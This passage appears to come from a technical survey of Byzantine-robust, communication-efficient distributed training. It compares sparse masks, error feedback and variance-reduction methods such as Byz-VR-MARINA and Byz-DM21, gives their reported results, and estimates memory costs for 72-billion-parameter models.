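With a random mask, workers no longer send the largest entries, which is the main advantage of SparseLoCo. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with 3% of the entries, the loss was 2.70 when workers sent the largest ones and 2.98 when they sent random ones. If workers share a mask, they don't have to send a 12-bit position with each two-bit value, so the same traffic can carry seven times as many values. This may not be enough to close the gap, because doubling the number of random entries only lowered the loss to 2.93.

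Dong (2026), in *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, proposes a shared mask that depends on the data. The method groups parameters into short rows. Each worker reports how large its entries are in each row, and the server ranks the rows by a trimmed mean of the reports. Corrupted workers could still push useless rows to the top, so the server adds a few random rows after it receives the reports. The random rows guarantee some progress on every part of the model even if attackers control the entire ranking.

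Dong tested this on a linear classifier with 7,850 parameters, using ten honest workers and two corrupted ones. The table gives percentage accuracy under the Min-Max attack. In the last three rows, workers send about a tenth of the parameters.

| What the workers send | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Each worker's own largest rows | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Shared random rows | 88.3 | 78.1 |
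| Shared mask of large and random rows | 88.5 | 78.4 |

Ranking the rows made no clear difference compared with choosing them at random. The method limits the length of each worker's contribution instead of taking a median, so the test does not show how a median would perform with such a mask. Ranking might matter more on a large language model, where random selection works much worse.

### Error feedback and hidden changes

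Error feedback makes honest updates harder to predict. Two workers may compute the same change for a parameter, but one sends it immediately while the other sends a larger, accumulated value several exchanges later. A corrupted worker's unusual value may therefore look like an honest value that has built up over time.

It also makes recomputation harder. To check an update exactly, a validator would need the worker's buffer, which depends on all of that worker's earlier updates. For 72 billion parameters at 32 bits, the buffer takes up 288 GB, almost 150 times the size of the update. Gauntlet's loss test avoids this problem because it requires only the update itself.

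### Variance reduction and double momentum

*Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* (Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues, 2022) reduces the noise by having workers send changes in the gradient. At most steps, each worker computes the gradient on the same examples at the old and new parameters and sends the compressed difference. Suppose one batch gives a gradient of 5.2 before a step and 5.1 after it, while another gives 3.9 and 3.8. The gradients differ by 1.3, but both changes are −0.1. Honest workers agree much more closely on the changes than on the gradients, which limits how far attackers can shift the aggregate.

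Byz-VR-MARINA was the first method with compression proven to converge for general non-convex losses against arbitrary attackers. The server can reject any message that has more entries than the compression allows. But at random steps, every worker has to send an uncompressed gradient computed on its entire dataset. For a language model that trains on a trillion tokens, one such step would take about as much computation as the whole training run. The experiments used logistic regression, with four honest workers and one corrupted worker.

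Li and colleagues avoid full gradients in Byz-DM21, which applies momentum twice. Each worker averages its gradients over time and then averages those averages. When both averages cover many steps, the second halves the remaining variance, which reduces the length of the noise by a further 29%. The worker then compresses the difference between the second average and a stored copy and sends it to the server, which adds it to its own copy.

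This also solves the median's problem with sparse updates, and it does not require a shared mask. The server applies the robust rule to the full-length copies, where an unsent coordinate keeps its earlier value instead of becoming zero, so each worker can send its own largest entries. In the proof, the permanent error depends on κ and on how much the workers' datasets differ, but not on the compression.

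Li and colleagues tested the method with 20 workers, eight of them corrupted. In logistic regression with a tenth of the entries sent, it converged faster than the older methods under four attacks. It sent the largest entries, while most of the older methods sent random ones, so the choice of entries may explain part of the advantage.

Differences between workers' datasets require another remedy. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) assign each portion of the data to several workers, and each worker sends a compressed average of its gradients over all its portions. These averages differ less from one another, so the robust rule makes smaller errors, but every worker has to compute several times as many gradients. This method is less necessary when all workers draw on the same large collection of text.

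Full-length copies of the updates take up the memory that compression seemed to save. With 20 workers and 72 billion parameters, the copies take 5.8 TB at 32 bits per parameter, and every peer would need that much if each ran the robust rule itself. The peers could instead split the copies into shards of 288 GB each, but they would then have to trust each other's results again.

Attackers can also use these copies to get around limits on message length. If the server only limits each message to length 1, a corrupted worker can send 100 messages in the same direction and build up a copy of length 100. Dong therefore limits the length of the accumulated copy. Covenant-72B's peers keep no copies of each other's updates, so limiting each message is enough to prevent this.
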